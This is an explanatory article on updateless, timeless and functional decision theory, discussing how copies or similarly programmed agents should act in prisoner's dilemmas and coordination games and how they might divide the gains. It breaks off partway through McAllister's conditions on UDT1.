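# Updateless Decision Theory and the Fair Division of Gains Between Linked Agents

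## What is the problem of dividing gains between linked agents?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. It usually treats the agent's choice as separate from everyone else's, but this does not fit some agents. Suppose a machine makes an exact duplicate of an agent, including its memories and habits of thought, and puts the two in identical rooms. They cannot communicate, but each knows that the other thinks exactly as it does. If both do their part in a task, they can earn money that neither could earn alone. The problem is whether each agent should do its part and, if they earn the money, who should get it.

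The two are instances, or separate runs, of one decision procedure. They are the extreme case of linked agents, whose choices vary together because their decision procedures are the same or similar. Two robots with the same program are linked, and two people who reason alike are linked more loosely. Several theories of choice were developed partly because of such cases. The most relevant here is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Under UDT, an agent should do whatever is best according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything. UDT's defenders have used it to argue that linked agents should share what they gain.

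### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns, uses these payments (the first copy's comes first in each cell):

| | Second copy cooperates | Second copy defects |
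|---|---|---|
| First copy cooperates | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| First copy defects | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their effects. A copy's choice has no effect on the other room, and defecting pays more whether the other copy cooperates ($5 against $3) or defects ($1 against $0). Copies that follow CDT therefore both defect, and each leaves with $1.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of them would be. Learning that one copy had cooperated would make it almost certain that the other had too, so cooperating ranks highest.

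The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation that both copies run. Each copy gets $3 if that output is "cooperate" and $1 if it is "defect", so TDT advises cooperating. Functional decision theory (FDT), a later statement of the same approach, gives the same advice.

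UDT gives the same answer through a rule about programs. The agent looks for every place where the world runs the agent's program on the input the agent has just received, and picks the output that leads to the best overall outcome. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) summarizes this as "You're all your copies at once." Two copies with the same memories in identical rooms receive the same input, so one output determines what both copies do.

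CDT alone recommends defecting, and it would do so even if the copies were certain to decide alike. David Lewis (1979) defended this view in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, using a version with larger stakes. Each player may take a thousand dollars, and gets a million if the other player declines to take his thousand. Lewis argued that whatever the other player does, taking the thousand leaves one a thousand dollars richer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, offer the same sums to an agent and her psychological twin, and observe that a pair who reason as Lewis did get $1,000 each when they could have had $1,000,000 each. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing their paper, says this objection assumes that a pattern of behaviour is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent. A causal theorist can reject this standard and reply that the game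 gives less money to people who reason well, so their smaller winnings are no evidence against their reasoning. The two sides disagree about how to judge a choice once the copies exist. If the agent could have bound itself before the copying, a causal theorist would also have told it to commit to cooperating, because that commitment would have caused both copies to cooperate.

The theories can disagree even when the copies are not exact. Let *p* be one copy's estimate of the probability that the other will make the same choice, whichever choice that is. With Hofstadter's payments, cooperating is worth 3*p* on average, and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is 5 − 4*p*. EDT therefore favours cooperating when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. This threshold depends heavily on the stakes. Lewis found that with a thousand dollars against a million, anything above 50.05% was enough, so even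 a very poor replica of oneself would suffice.

### Cooperation, coordination and division

Such cases raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the agents should cooperate, how they can settle on one plan, and how much each one gets. The differences are hard to see in the table above because the game is symmetric and the payments build in an even split, so once the copies decide to cooperate, the other two questions are already answered.

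Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma isolates the problem of coordination. A trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering a billion dollars to anyone who sends him a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. Otherwise, nobody receives anything. The twenty may not communicate, and the winner may not share. Goodwill doesn't help, because thinkers who all reason to the same act send twenty telegrams or none. Hofstadter's solution is a common plan that uses chance, in which each thinker rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only if one particular face comes up. Exactly one telegram then arrives about 38% of the time, which gives each thinker a little under a 2% chance of the billion.

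This plan also divides the prize in a peculiar way, since everyone has an equal chance beforehand but one person ends up with all of it. A player with a bad roll may ask why she should not write anyway, since she wins nothing by holding back. Hofstadter answers that if she would drop her decision to abide by the die after a bad roll, she never really made that decision. This is a good account of what deciding means, but it is less clearly a reason for her to hold back. The same problem will arise whenever a plan that was good for everyone beforehand turns out badly for someone.

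A small change to the two-copy game raises all three questions at once. If the lone defector's payment rises from $5 to $7 and the other payments stay the same, two cooperators still collect $6 between them, but a cooperator and a defector collect $7, so the copies would do best to choose differently. In identical rooms they can do that only by chance. The best plan is for each to roll a die and defect on a six, which earns each about $3.08 on average. If the rooms are visibly numbered 1 and 2, the plan "cooperate in room 1, defect in room 2" earns the full $7 every time, or $3.50 on average to an agent that does not yet know which room it will be in. (Dai's first version of UDT could miss such a plan, and he later revised it, as UDT1.1, to choose the whole plan at once.) But the copy in room 1 cooperates and gets nothing. If money can pass between the rooms afterwards, should the copy in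 room 2 send some, and how much?

### The terms of the problem

In the example of the numbered rooms, "cooperate" is an action, while "cooperate in room 1, defect in room 2" is a policy, a complete rule that specifies an action for every observation an instance might make. In *Updateless decision theories* (2016), Yudkowsky treats choosing between policies as the defining feature of the whole family. An updateless agent looks for the best mapping from sense inputs to actions, whereas agents following other theories first update their beliefs on the input and then look for the best action.

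A policy can be judged ex ante, before an instance learns its own position, or ex post, after it does. The policy for the numbered rooms is worth $3.50 to each copy ex ante. Ex post, it is worth nothing to the copy that sees a 1 and $7 to the copy that sees a 2.

Whether that difference matters depends on what the copies want. They have shared preferences if they rank outcomes in the same way, whoever benefits. For example, two copies that both want to give as much as possible to one hospital do not mind which of them hands over the $7. They have indexical preferences if each cares about what happens to itself. Indexical words, such as "I" and "here", refer to different things depending on who says them. Two selfish copies may think exactly alike and still want different outcomes, because each thinks "I want the money" and "I" refers to a different agent in each room. Armstrong (2017), in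 *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, studies agents that do not know which of several positions they occupy, and finds that their decisions depend on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another. Dai's original formulation gives the agent preferences about how whole world-programs run, which suits the hospital donors well but leaves no obvious place for a copy's wish to receive the money itself.

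The two remaining terms come from bargaining theory. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they don't agree on a division, and gains are measured from that point. If the copies would otherwise both defect, the disagreement point is $1 each, so an even split of the $7 gives each copy $3.50, a gain of $2.50. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, as when both copies in the original game switch from defecting to cooperating.

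The policy for the numbered rooms is an ex ante Pareto improvement over mutual defection, since each copy expects $3.50 instead of $1. It is not an ex post improvement, because the copy in room 1 ends up a dollar worse off. Any payment from $1 to $6 from room 2 to room 1 fixes this. If the copies would otherwise have cooperated for $3 each, the payment has to be between $3 and $4. In both cases, the idea of a Pareto improvement doesn't determine which payment in the range to choose. The link between the copies doesn't determine it either, at least not directly. It explains how they can trust each other to carry out a plan, but many different plans would work. The choice of payment doesn't matter to copies with shared preferences, since the total is $7 regardless. Copies with indexical preferences do have gains to divide, but so far they have no rule for dividing them.

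### How the theories arose

Philosophers came to linked choice through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. One visibly holds a thousand dollars. The other is opaque and holds a million if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Nozick had already described a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Lewis later argued that the two puzzles are the same. A predictor could work by building a replica of the agent and watching what it does, and the most readily available replica of a prisoner is the other prisoner. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Lewis added that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", so it is hard to dismiss Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to teach anything.

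In his June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, Hofstadter argued that rational players should cooperate. If reasoning can determine the right choice, he argued, every rational thinker will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Each player therefore only has to ask whether she would get more if everyone cooperated or if everyone defected. He called thinkers superrational if they reason in this way and rely on one another to do so. He then tested the idea on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen friends defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each.

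The result is poor evidence about what is rational, since a causal theorist would have predicted it and Hofstadter simply deplored it. But it does expose a weak point in his argument, because two people can both be rational without running the same procedure. His friends were all clever and had all read the same letter, yet they did not reason alike. Even among those who cooperated, one tossed a coin and another did not want to go on record as a defector.

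TDT and UDT start from the narrower assumption. Both took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where Yudkowsky had described what TDT could do without publishing the full theory. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, and wrote his own post as a synthesis of ideas already circulating on the forum. A comment on the post raised a hard case in which two people each design an AI, and the AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. If the designers would themselves defect in such a game, they should apparently build AIs that defect, even if that means writing an exception into an otherwise updateless program. This worry applies to agents with separate origins but not to exact copies.

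In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post, Yudkowsky allowed that Dai and another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, might have solved one of TDT's open problems. He has since credited them as co-inventors of the updateless approach. His long 2010 report presents TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality, but adds the qualification that agents can reach mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma only "under certain circumstances". According to Yudkowsky, even if both players are rational, the outputs of their computations must be the same, or at least correlated, and each player must have grounds for believing so.

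## Why can an instance not treat its choice as separate?

Whether a copy should cooperate with its duplicate depends on two probabilities. Let *c* be the probability that the other copy cooperates if this one cooperates, and *d* the probability that the other cooperates if this one defects. With Hofstadter's payments ($3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect and $5 for a lone defector), cooperating earns an average of 3*c* dollars, and defecting earns 5*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + 4*d*. A copy that wants money should therefore cooperate when 3*c* is greater than 1 + 4*d*.

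CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT can all use this sum. They differ over what "supposing" means, and so over whether *c* and *d* can differ. An agent that treats its choice as separate assumes that *c* and *d* are equal.

### Where the other copy's act enters the sum

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents the causal calculation with a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each copy's act has its own node, and no arrow joins the two. To evaluate an act, the agent cuts the arrows that lead into its own node, sets the node to "cooperate" or "defect", and follows the outgoing arrows to the payment. This operation, called an intervention, does not change the other copy's node, so *c* and *d* are equal. If both are *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + *q* more, however likely the other copy is to cooperate.

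An agent that follows EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead, so for exact copies *c* is 1, *d* is 0, and the agent gets $3 by cooperating or $1 by defecting. But Soares and Fallenstein point out a difficulty for an agent that knows itself well. If it is certain that it will defect, then "I cooperate" has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Adding a little uncertainty makes them defined, but they can be misleading. For example, if the agent would cooperate only after cosmic rays had damaged its circuits, then cooperating is mainly evidence of damage.

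EDT also counts correlations that seem irrelevant to the choice. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone both to fatal throat abscesses and to chewing gum. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum helps both groups, but it is also evidence of carrying the gene, because carriers do most of the chewing. A simple version of EDT therefore advises against it. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who notices her own urge to chew already has this evidence, so she learns nothing more from chewing. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would ignore this correlation and keep the one between the two copies.

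Yudkowsky's argument for TDT begins with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. Someone could know exactly how each machine works and still not know the answer. If she learns that the Mars display shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus display does too. The usual rules for causal graphs don't allow this inference, because once she knows everything that goes into both machines, learning one result should not change what she expects of the other. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky concludes that the graph lacks a node for the result of the multiplication, an abstract fact on which both displays depend.

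A TDT agent applies the same idea to its own decision:

1. It adds a node for the output of the computation it is running, which it doesn't yet know, and draws arrows from that node to every act that depends on the output. In the case of the two rooms, the arrows run to both copies' acts.
2. It takes as given what it knows about the starting state of its computation. After that, its output carries no further news about whatever put it in that state, such as a gene.
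3. For each possible output, it intervenes on the new node, follows the arrows, and works out the average utility of what results.
4. It returns the output with the highest average.

In Yudkowsky's notation, the agent picks the action *A* that maximizes the following sum over outcomes *O*:

Σ Utility(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

The box-arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both copies cooperate, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, so *c* is 1 and *d* is 0. The sum includes the other copy's act because it follows from the shared output, even though nothing in one room affects the other. In the chewing-gum problem, no arrow runs from the output to anyone's genes, so the TDT agent chews gum.

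UDT1, Dai's first version of UDT, needs no causal graph. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent has its own source code, *S*, and a string *X* that contains all its memories and sensory data. It has to choose an output string, *Y*. It treats the world as a program that runs *S* somewhere inside it. For the two rooms, the program might look like this:

```
def world():
    first = S("you are in the room")
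    second = S("you are in the room")
    return payments(first, second)
```

This program calls *S* twice on the input that the agent has just received. The agent works out what follows logically if *S* returns "cooperate" on that input, and what follows if *S* returns "defect". McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of returning *Y* on input *X* as a sum over the possible runs *E* of the world-program:

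EU(*Y*) = Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here U(*E*) is the utility of a run, and M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the program runs in that way if the agent returns *Y*. The two-room program has four conceivable runs, one for each cell of the payment table. If *Y* is "cooperate", M assigns probability 1 to the run in which both copies cooperate. If *Y* is "defect", it assigns probability 1 to the run in which both defect. An agent that values the total paid out therefore compares $6 with $2. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition". He assumed the agent had one because how to reason under mathematical uncertainty was an open problem.

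### The fallacy of the twins

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this kind of reasoning the fallacy of the twins. Like Lewis, he argues that a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, even if the two think alike. He has a similar objection to Kant's categorical imperative, which he reads as a rule to do what one would like everyone to do. Bergstrom (2014) quotes him as saying that cooperating on this ground is wishful thinking, which is never rational.

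A game theorist can also object that the twins argument replaces the prisoner's dilemma with a different problem. If the copies can choose independently, all four cells of the table are possible and defecting is better. If they can't, they are in effect one player choosing between $3 each and $1 each.

Defenders of TDT and UDT can largely accept this description of exact copies. Soares and Fallenstein observe that one of two identical deterministic agents cannot cooperate while the other defects, so an agent that hopes for the $5 is counting on an outcome it knows it cannot reach. The other copy's program and input do determine its act, but the same program and input determine this copy's act too. An agent is therefore inconsistent if it treats its own act as open and its duplicate's as fixed. The charge of wishful thinking doesn't fit well either, because the copy infers what the other will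 do from knowing that they run the same program, rather than hoping that others will follow its example. Hofstadter's friends had no such knowledge, so the charge applies better to them.

This reply doesn't refute the causal theorist, who judges a choice only by what it causes. An example from Soares and Fallenstein helps show where the disagreement lies. If engineers can change one copy's program after the copying, they should make it defect, because the other copy will carry on as before. If they are writing the program that both copies will run, they should make it cooperate. A causal theorist thinks a copy's own deliberation is like the first case, because it is an event in one room. A defender of TDT thinks that a copy runs the shared program when it deliberates, so reaching a conclusion is more like writing the program for both.

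The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described this kind of influence as being able to write on whiteboards light-years away. *Notes on Can you control the past*, a set of comments on his essay, attributes the apparent magic to a faulty framing. TDT can be defended without assuming a signal between the whiteboards, just as the calculators can show the same number without a signal between them.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests getting cooperation another way, by changing what the agents want. Suppose each copy values the other's dollars as much as its own. If the other copy cooperates, cooperating produces $6 in total and defecting produces $5. If the other defects, cooperating produces $5 and defecting produces $2. Cooperating is better in both cases, so even a causal agent will do it. Schwarz would rather build an agent like this than one that follows FDT. But his proposal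 gives the copies shared preferences, so it removes the question of how to divide the gains without answering it. It doesn't always solve the coordination problem either. If the lone defector's payment rises to $7, each copy should do the opposite of what the other does, and neither knows what the other will do.

### Supposing that a program returns what it does not

The case for cooperating depends on a supposition that is hard to make precise. If the copies will in fact defect, then to find the value of cooperating they have to consider what would follow if their program returned "cooperate". But what a program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, so they are supposing something mathematically false. An FDT agent does this explicitly when it evaluates an act by supposing that FDT itself outputs that act for the problem at hand. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never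 explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition, and he knows of no good model for supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap as FDT's main open question.

Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction. They might assume that there is a largest prime, and then accept whatever follows, including contradictions. Schwarz argues that if FDT's suppositions worked this way, anything would follow from them. A copy that is going to defect could conclude that if it cooperated, the other copy would both cooperate and defect, which would not help it choose.

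If the agent doesn't draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, Schwarz replies, those beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. The agent is certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the program returns "defect", but it is also certain that the program returns "cooperate". This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that assumes coherent probabilities. The theorem derives a rule for maximizing expected utility from simpler constraints on preference.

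Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer to this problem can assume that FDT's answers to other problems stay the same. If it can't, FDT might recommend an act here because of the advantages of some other act in a different situation.

He would prefer a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who cooperates in this situation". This works well for copies from a duplicating machine, because if the original had been a cooperator, both copies would have been too. It works less well for two robots that happened to get the same program from separate factories, because supposing that one robot is a different kind of agent doesn't obviously change the other.

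TDT's interventions partly address the worry that anything follows from a falsehood. When the agent intervenes on a node, it cuts the arrows leading into the node and keeps those leading out, so it sets aside the facts that determine the node's output. Supposing that 123 × 456 is 56,086 then changes only the displays on Mars and Venus. But someone has to decide where the arrows go, including whether the supposition should also change the value of 246 × 456, which is twice 123 × 456. Yudkowsky admits that TDT is incomplete here, and that he has no general method for drawing graphs in which some computations depend on others, correlate with them imperfectly, or reason about them without simulating them.

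McAllister's definition of UDT1 avoids incoherent numbers by requiring the probabilities in M to add up to one for every input and output the agent considers. This requirement doesn't determine which probabilities are correct, so Schwarz's main question remains open.

Another approach uses proofs. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a discussion on LessWrong, applies it to twins, one in a red room and one in a blue room. The agent first proves that the difference between the rooms doesn't affect what the program does. It follows that if the program cooperates in one room, both twins cooperate, and if it defects in one room, both defect. Mutual cooperation gives them a better outcome, so the agent cooperates. Each step is an ordinary theorem, but the method works only while the agent hasn't proved what it will do. If it could already prove that it defects, it could also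 prove "if I cooperate, I get nothing", because in standard logic a conditional with a false first half is always true.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a later list of open problems, Dai asks how to define these logical conditionals or counterfactuals and whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions. He knew of no definitive solution to any problem on the list. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* finds it unclear what metaphysics would make sense of logical counterfactuals at all. Supporters of FDT also acknowledge gaps, as the title of *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* indicates. One commenter there describes FDT as a single formalization within a broader family and warns against telling the AI model Claude to follow it exactly.

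*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse between intuitions and proposes understanding such theories in terms of commitment. This would make the supposition easier, because an agent can suppose that it made a commitment without supposing that any mathematics is different. But two copies that wake up in their rooms may never have committed to anything, and the theories were supposed to explain their choice.

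### How similar must the agents be?

Agents can be linked without sharing any code. Dai considers a world that runs a different program, *S′*, which always returns the same output as *S*. An agent that chooses the output of *S* also determines the output of *S′*. The match can also be partial, for example when the programs agree only on some inputs.

The two agents' choices don't have to match every time. With Hofstadter's payments, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if they match more than about 71% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein recommend cooperating with an opponent that takes the same action 90% of the time. They add that an AI could face the same problem with its own programmers, if the programmers know it well enough to predict its choice with 90% accuracy. The programmers don't have to think like the AI, because their knowledge of it links their choice to its own.

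People can easily overestimate a link if they look only at how often two agents act alike. Yudkowsky once took the claim that everyone would obviously defect as evidence that the players' decisions were highly correlated. Dai replied that if nobody smoked and nobody got cancer, this would not show that smoking and cancer were correlated. Two machines that always defect will always match, but neither would cooperate if the other did. Agents should cooperate because of the difference between *c* and *d*, which a record of identical acts doesn't reveal.

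Dai also doubted that following the same decision theory was enough. Two UDT agents may have different starting beliefs, rules of thumb and goals, so they may not be running the same computation in any useful sense. Their beliefs about the link can also be self-fulfilling. If one agent initially suspects that others are like it and another suspects that they aren't, the first may cooperate and the second defect, which confirms that they weren't much alike. Dai adds that a UDT agent can read its own source code and treat its link with another program as a mathematical problem. Humans can't do this, so it is unclear how they should estimate *c* and *d* for one another.

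Whether an agent should cooperate also depends on the size of the linked group. Suppose an agent shares its procedure with a fraction *s* of its possible opponents, and everyone else always defects. Then *c* is *s* and *d* is 0, so the agent should cooperate if *s* is more than a third. If everyone else always cooperates, *c* is 1 and *d* is 1 − *s*, and the agent should cooperate only if *s* is more than a half. A small linked group can therefore gain by defecting against a large group that always cooperates.

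Yudkowsky noticed this advantage but doubted that agents could acquire it on purpose. If a member of a large group uses random noise to make itself less like the others, the others have the same reason to do so and will try it too. And if every small group reasons that it is small enough to defect, their shared reasoning makes them one large group.

### Two TDT agents and one CDT agent

In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai described a case in which an outsider does profit. A player submits an AI to join two AIs that run TDT, and a host picks two of the three at random for a single prisoner's dilemma. The TDT agents can see the code of the AI that the player submitted, but they don't know which opponent they are facing. (Dai's payments were slightly different, but the argument also works with Hofstadter's.)

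If the player submits a CDT agent, each TDT agent is equally likely to face the CDT agent or the other TDT agent. If a TDT agent cooperates, the other TDT agent does too, but the CDT agent defects, so cooperating earns an average of (3 + 0)/2, or $1.50. If a TDT agent defects, any opponent also defects, and it earns $1. The TDT agents therefore cooperate. The CDT agent always faces one of them, so it earns $5. If the player had submitted a third TDT agent instead, all three would have cooperated and the player's agent would have earned $3.

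This troubled Dai because Yudkowsky had argued that on a large class of problems, agents able to rewrite themselves would choose to behave like TDT agents. Here a player should submit a CDT agent even if she follows TDT herself. If she had to play in person and could rewrite herself first, she should become an agent that defects. The two TDT agents in the example can't rewrite themselves, so no decision of theirs would correspond to her decision to rewrite herself.

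Yudkowsky replied that the case fell outside the class of problems he had in mind, because the TDT agents respond to how the player's AI decides as well as to what it decides. He added that a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it would win the same $5 as the CDT agent without being rational. The TDT agents might instead defect whenever the player submits a CDT agent. She would then get $1 for submitting a CDT agent and $3 for submitting a TDT agent.

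Dai questioned whether such a threat would be credible. Suppose everyone knows that most players started as CDT agents. The TDT agents see only the final code, so they can't distinguish those players from a TDT agent that rewrote itself as a CDT agent. By defecting, they would each give up 50 cents on average to punish players who, for the most part, never made the choice the threat was meant to deter. Yudkowsky conceded that TDT lacked an account of whose decision comes logically first, a gap that becomes more serious when agents can read each other's code.

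Free-riding can also arise in larger games. *Decision theory paradox* describes an evolutionary tournament in which agents meet in groups of three and the winners have more children. A TDT agent cooperates if at least one of the other two also runs TDT. A machine that always defects has eight children when grouped with two TDT agents, while each agent in a group of three TDT agents has six.

Dai's later list includes a version with a large population, mostly of TDT or UDT agents, in which nobody knows who the few CDT agents are. Let *q* be the chance of meeting a TDT agent, and suppose it is high enough for the TDT agents to cooperate. They average 3*q*, while the CDT agents average 1 + 4*q*. The difference is 1 + *q*, the same margin by which defecting came out ahead in the causal calculation for two copies. The assumption behind that calculation is true for a CDT agent in this population,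 because its defection doesn't change the TDT agents' choices. A TDT agent can't get the same result by defecting, since the others would defect with it, so the case doesn't show that the TDT agents are choosing badly. It does undermine the argument that every agent would do better by becoming a TDT agent.

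## Why choose one policy for all instances?

Two copies in identical rooms receive the same input, so UDT1 only has to choose one output for both. If the rooms are numbered, the copies still run the same program but on different inputs, and the program's output on one input doesn't determine its output on another. Dai found a simple game in which UDT1 seems to fail for this reason. He revised the theory so that an agent chooses its responses to all inputs together.

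### Two copies that must choose differently

In Dai's game, a powerful being called Omega tells an agent that it has just copied the agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

A person could easily think of a plan such as "take A if you are number 1 and B if you are number 2". Dai wanted to know whether an algorithm could find such a plan just by working out what each possible output implies about the other copy.

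Copy 1 runs the program *S* on the input "1". To evaluate option A, it has to work out what *S* returns on "2" if *S* returns A on "1". Suppose *S* also returns A on "2" in that case and, by symmetry, returns B on "2" if it returns B on "1". Then both options are worth nothing, and the copies choose the same option and get nothing.

Suppose instead that the copies choose differently, so that if copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B, and vice versa. Both options now seem worth $10, so copy 1 needs a way to break the tie. It might take the option that comes first in the alphabet, which is A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing, and the assumption that they would choose differently is false.

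Being unsure what the other copy will do doesn't help. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to take A or B, each option is worth $5 on average, so both copies again follow the alphabetical rule and take A. If they tossed separate coins instead, they would choose differently only half the time.

### The UDT1.1 rule

A UDT1.1 agent begins by putting its input aside. It lists every mapping from inputs to outputs that it could implement and works out what would happen under each. Dai's game has four:

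| Mapping | Copy 1 takes | Copy 2 takes | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*₁ | A | A | $0 |
| *S*₂ | B | B | $0 |
| *S*₃ | A | B | $10 |
| *S*₄ | B | A | $10 |

*S*₃ and *S*₄ are equally good, so UDT1.1 needs a tie-breaking rule too. In Dai's example the agent takes *S*₃, the earlier of the two. Both copies go through the same list and choose the same mapping, then each looks up its own number. Copy 1 finds A and copy 2 finds B. A fixed tie-breaking rule lets the copies choose different actions here because each applies it to the mapping, which covers both copies. Under UDT1, each copy applied such a rule only to its own action, so both chose the same one.

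McAllister states the rule in the same notation as UDT1. For each mapping *f*, the agent calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where M(*f*, *E*) is now the probability of the run *E* if the agent implements the whole mapping *f*. The agent finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving input *X*, returns *f*\*(*X*). The probabilities are prior ones, since the calculation doesn't use *X*. An agent that remembers *f*\* therefore never has to calculate an expected utility again.

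In UDT1, M took a single input and a single output, so it had to include a guess about what the agent would do on other inputs. UDT1.1 doesn't need this guess because *f* specifies the output for every input. To evaluate *S*₃, the agent only has to determine what the world-program does when copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B.

Dai called this fix straightforward when all the agents already have the same source code and the same preferences. His game meets the second condition even if the copies are selfish, because they always receive the same amount and so agree about which outcomes are best.

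### More than a way to break ties

Both theories run into a tie in Dai's game, but Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to LessWrong, rejects the view that UDT1.1 is a cleverer way of breaking ties. In the discussion of his post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he describes a game with no tie to break. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100. If neither obeys, they win nothing.

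Obeying pays more whatever the other player does, so a causal agent would have no trouble with the game. Slepnev, working with a proof-based version of the theory, argues that UDT1 does have trouble. A UDT1 player told to press button 1 looks for a proof of what everyone given that instruction will win if they all take some action. It would like to prove "if everyone told to press button 1 complies, we win $500". But the other player may have been told to press button 2, and the supposition leaves that player's action open, so there is no easy proof of any particular payment.

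A UDT1.1 player looks for facts about whole mappings from instructions to buttons, of which there are again four. The player chooses "Press the button you are told to press" because it provably wins $500 whatever the instructions are. "Press the other button" wins nothing. "Always press button 1" and "Always press button 2" each win $500, $100 or nothing, depending on how many players were told to press that button.

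Slepnev contrasts this with a second game in which Alice and Bob get no instructions. If both press button 1, both win $100, and if both press button 2, both win $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. This game has two Nash equilibria in which each player settles on one button. Both pressing button 1 is an equilibrium because a player who alone switched to button 2 would lose the $100. UDT1 still finds the better equilibrium, because the players receive the same input and UDT1 can prove what happens if both press button 2.

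According to Slepnev, UDT1 can already choose among equilibria when the players receive the same input. UDT1.1 corrects how the agent handles observations and makes more equilibria reachable, such as the one in which Alice and Bob obey different instructions.

Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on formal versions of UDT, disagreed. The best overall policy is an equilibrium, so in his view an agent that chooses a whole policy is selecting an equilibrium. He also doubted that UDT1 solves the $100 and $200 game. A UDT1 agent succeeds if it believes that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated in the right way, but nothing in the theory ensures that it will believe this. He saw no difficulty for UDT1 in the game with instructions unless a player thinks that its own obedience makes the other player's less likely.

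Slepnev thought much of his disagreement with Demski came from their using different versions of UDT1. Slepnev's version looks for proofs, while Demski's assigns probabilities. Slepnev accepted that the distinction between UDT1 and UDT1.1 might be less clear if the agent used probabilities, but thought nobody could tell until someone formalized the "mathematical intuition" that supplies them.

Slepnev changes Dai's game so that both copies prefer one of the two successful outcomes. For example, each might get $12 if copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, $10 if they do the reverse, and nothing if they choose the same option. This breaks the tie between the best plans, but Slepnev says UDT1 still fails because it can't prove what copy 1's choice implies. An agent that uses probabilities would succeed if it assumed that the copies choose differently, since copy 1 would expect $12 from A and copy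 2 would expect $12 from B. If it assumed that they choose the same option, it would expect nothing from either. UDT1.1 succeeds without any such assumption.

Whether UDT1.1 selects an equilibrium or just finds one depends on the game. In Dai's original game it picks one of two equally good equilibria, and in the game with instructions there is only one to find. When it has to select, the choice is easy because all the instances agree about which outcomes are best.

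### Could UDT1 have found the answer?

McAllister questioned whether Dai's game refutes UDT1 at all. UDT1 doesn't specify where M comes from, so he supplied an M with which the copies win. On input "1", M assigns probability 1 to copy 2 taking B, whatever copy 1 does. Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, so it takes A. On input "2", M assigns probability 1 to copy 1 taking A, whatever copy 2 does. Copy 2 then expects $10 from B and nothing from A, so it takes B. Both predictions are correct, and each copy gets $10.

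Each copy of this agent treats the other's choice as fixed, as a causal decision theorist would, and makes no assumption about whether the copies match.

Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had worked out the right answer himself and then built it into M. The same trick could produce a UDT1 agent that makes any choice in any game, including the worst one.

McAllister answered with three conditions on M that don't mention the right answer:

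1. M is certain about what follows from each output.
2. The agent receives the utility it expects from the output it chooses.
3. If someone forced one copy to give its other output and left the other copy alone, the result would be what M had predicted for that output.

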